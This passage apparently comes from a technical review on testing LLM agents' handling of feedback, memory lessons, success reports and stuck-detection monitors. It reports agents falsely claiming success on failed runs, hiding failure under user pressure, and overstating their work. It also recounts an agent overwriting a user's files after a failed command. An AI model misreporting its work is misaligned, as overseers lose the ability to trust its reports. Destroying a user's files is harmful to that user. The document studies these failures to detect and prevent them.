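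Trusted evidence can also hide an agent's dependence on a bad source. In one baggage task, the user had authorised two bags, while an old stored preference said four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers deleted the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons across four models. The tasks deliberately mix good and bad sources, so these rates don't estimate how often such errors occur in normal use.

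The battery could also test whether an agent takes a message's source into account. The tester could deliver the message "finished" once from the job system and once in a comment on a web page. An agent that fetches the output in both cases is responding to the message but not to its source. Liao and colleagues didn't test this, since they marked authority with a line of text and didn't change the channel the information came through.

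### Does the agent use its stored experience?

Some agents keep records of earlier tasks and retrieve the relevant ones when a new task begins. A raw record is the full series of actions and observations from a successful run. A condensed record is a short lesson drawn from one or more runs, such as "check the filters before searching". In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited both kinds of record in four such systems.

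Researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also altered the condensed lessons, for example by garbling key details or replacing the whole text with meaningless symbols. Removing or replacing the raw records lowered performance on most tasks. Most changes to the condensed lessons had little or no effect, including in larger models.

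One of the systems, ReasoningBank, stores only condensed lessons, so the agent could not have ignored them in favor of raw records. Deleting the lessons lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons or symbols lowered it little and sometimes raised it slightly. Much of the benefit evidently didn't depend on the lessons' content, yet a developer who compared only "memory on" with "memory off" would have concluded that the agent had learned from its past.

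Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons why models neglect the lessons: many lessons are too vague to guide an action, the models give more weight to the current run, and some tasks need only knowledge from training. They examined the second reason by estimating how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen3-32B's output. The lessons contributed little throughout the network, and the current run contributed most in the later layers. But the current run contains both actions and observations, so this doesn't establish which of the two the model was following.

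The evidence for the third reason is weak because there is little data. On one set of 100 questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 with its normal memory and 63 to 65 after the edits. On another, it scored 48 with its normal memory and 43 to 47 after the edits. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In some web tasks, the agent succeeded without the lessons and failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, most of these failures involved a lesson that distracted it from the user's goal. On shopping tasks, the share was 79.2%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, but they suggest that an agent can follow a bad lesson even if it ignores most others. The battery can test this at a frozen point by replacing the retrieved lesson with its opposite and, separately, with a lesson from an unrelated task.

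### Reports of success

Many developers learn how a run went from the agent's final message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents claimed in these messages with the final state of the environment, using customer service tasks and AppWorld. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, did the same for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The table gives the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

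| Source | Tasks | Failed runs | Claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Airline service | 393 | 45% |
| Advani | Retail service | 895 | 47% |
| Advani | Telecom service | 442 | 3% |
| Advani | AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Desktop tasks | 71 | 90% |

The AppWorld figure comes from old models and covers only runs with an explicit report, from two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. The rate may be low in the telecom tasks because the simulated user could check the state of the system independently, but there was only one such set of tasks. In customer service, rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

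These are shares of failures. Someone who has just read "done" needs to know how often such a claim is true, which *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that design objects in CAD software, calls claim precision:

claim precision = Pr(task succeeded | agent claimed success)

The desktop agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, a precision of 80.7%. On the same tasks, the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a precision of 44.9%. Precision also drops when the environment becomes harder. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based browser agents declared nearly every altered task complete, and 54–85% of those runs had failed.

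A false claim of success doesn't prove that the agent ignored its feedback, because the agent may have received no sign of failure. In one browser task, Gemini-3.1-Pro submitted a return, received a forged message that it had succeeded, and stopped without checking the order's status. In other cases the agent had clearly noticed a problem. One desktop agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", but later declared the task done and scored zero.

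Zhu and colleagues made the failure visible, but with ordinary instructions six models still claimed success in 22.8% of responses. In the three models tested first, the false claims were concentrated in tasks where the user demanded a choice between fixed answers (85.0%) or asked the agent to conceal the failure. The rate was close to zero when the request was neutral. These models could recognise a failed tool call, but pressure from the user often led them to claim success anyway.

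Telling the models not to make unsupported claims lowered the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring a report with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%. The tool had failed in every task, so the experiment didn't test whether requiring the report would also make agents doubt correct results.

Reports from real work are often wrong in subtler ways. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from developers' sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after a user objected. Only 13.3% misdescribed an observation or an action, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was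 "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it came from the previous version, and the new one had not started.

Another language model is a poor safeguard if it only reads the transcript. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service runs, and even with the full task specification, none was much better than guessing at telling false claims from true ones. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple word-frequency classifier that flagged a tenth of the runs caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it needed retraining for each type of task.

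In ordinary use, an agent that continues on a false assumption can destroy a user's files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that this happened with Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. He had asked it to move a folder's contents into a new folder. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent moved the files anyway, overwriting all but one. This probably happened because a move command can treat the name of a missing folder as a new file name, so each file replaces the one before.

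The published summaries don't establish whether the failed command returned an error message. If it did, the agent ignored its feedback. If it didn't, the agent should have listed the folders before moving anything, because the moves were hard to undo. A tester could freeze the transcript just after the failed command and, in separate runs, give the agent a success message, an error or an empty result. The agent should move the files only after the success message.

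### Stuck detectors and retry rules

A harness can also watch for trouble while the agent works. Some desktop agents, such as VLAA-GUI, have built-in loop breakers and checks on their own results. Kumar and colleagues built a separate monitor that never changes what the agent reads. It tracks several signs of trouble, including how much the agent writes, how often the screen returns to an earlier state, and how often the reasoning contains phrases such as "not working". It combines them into a score S_t for each step, and adds up the scores:

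W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total W_t reaches a set threshold. If three suspicious steps in a row each score 1.5, W_t rises from 0 to 3, and a calm step that scores −1.5 then lowers it to 1. The alarm therefore responds to continued difficulty rather than to a single odd step.

The researchers set the threshold using successful runs, so that at most about 10% of them would trigger an alarm. The monitor caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. With the same limit on false alarms, counting the words the agent produced caught 34%, so most of the benefit came from failing runs being longer. Handing the task to a stronger planner after an alarm raised the number of solved tasks from 290 to 305 out of 361. The monitor was weak at catching agents that failed quickly and without visible difficulty, as often happens when an agent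 wrongly treats a task as finished.

Simpler rules have similar blind spots, because each looks for a particular fault.

| Rule | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after several identical calls with identical results | An exact loop | The same failed approach in different words |
| Limit the number of steps | A long run without progress | A quick false claim of success |
| Flag a repeated action after the agent writes that it will try something else | An agent that notices a problem but doesn't act on it | An agent that never mentions the problem |
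| Retry a failed call automatically | A temporary fault, such as a timeout | A call with the wrong arguments |
| Check the final state before accepting "done" | A false claim of success | Damage outside the state it checks |

The first rule will also stop an agent that is correctly waiting for a slow job, unless the harness exempts status checks. Stopping a loop also doesn't give the agent a better action, as Chen and colleagues found when they blocked repeated calls.

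Retrying helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. If a service fails at random 20% of the time, three independent attempts will all fail only 0.8% of the time. But if the agent has named a tool that doesn't exist, all three will fail in the same way, so the harness should return the error to the agent immediately. The harness also shouldn't automatically retry a payment or a message after a timeout, because the first attempt may have gone through.

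If the harness automatically retries a failed call and shows the model only the eventual success, the model's next call is not evidence of how it handles failure. The tester should therefore take the frozen transcripts from the exact text the model received, not from the harness's log of what it ran.
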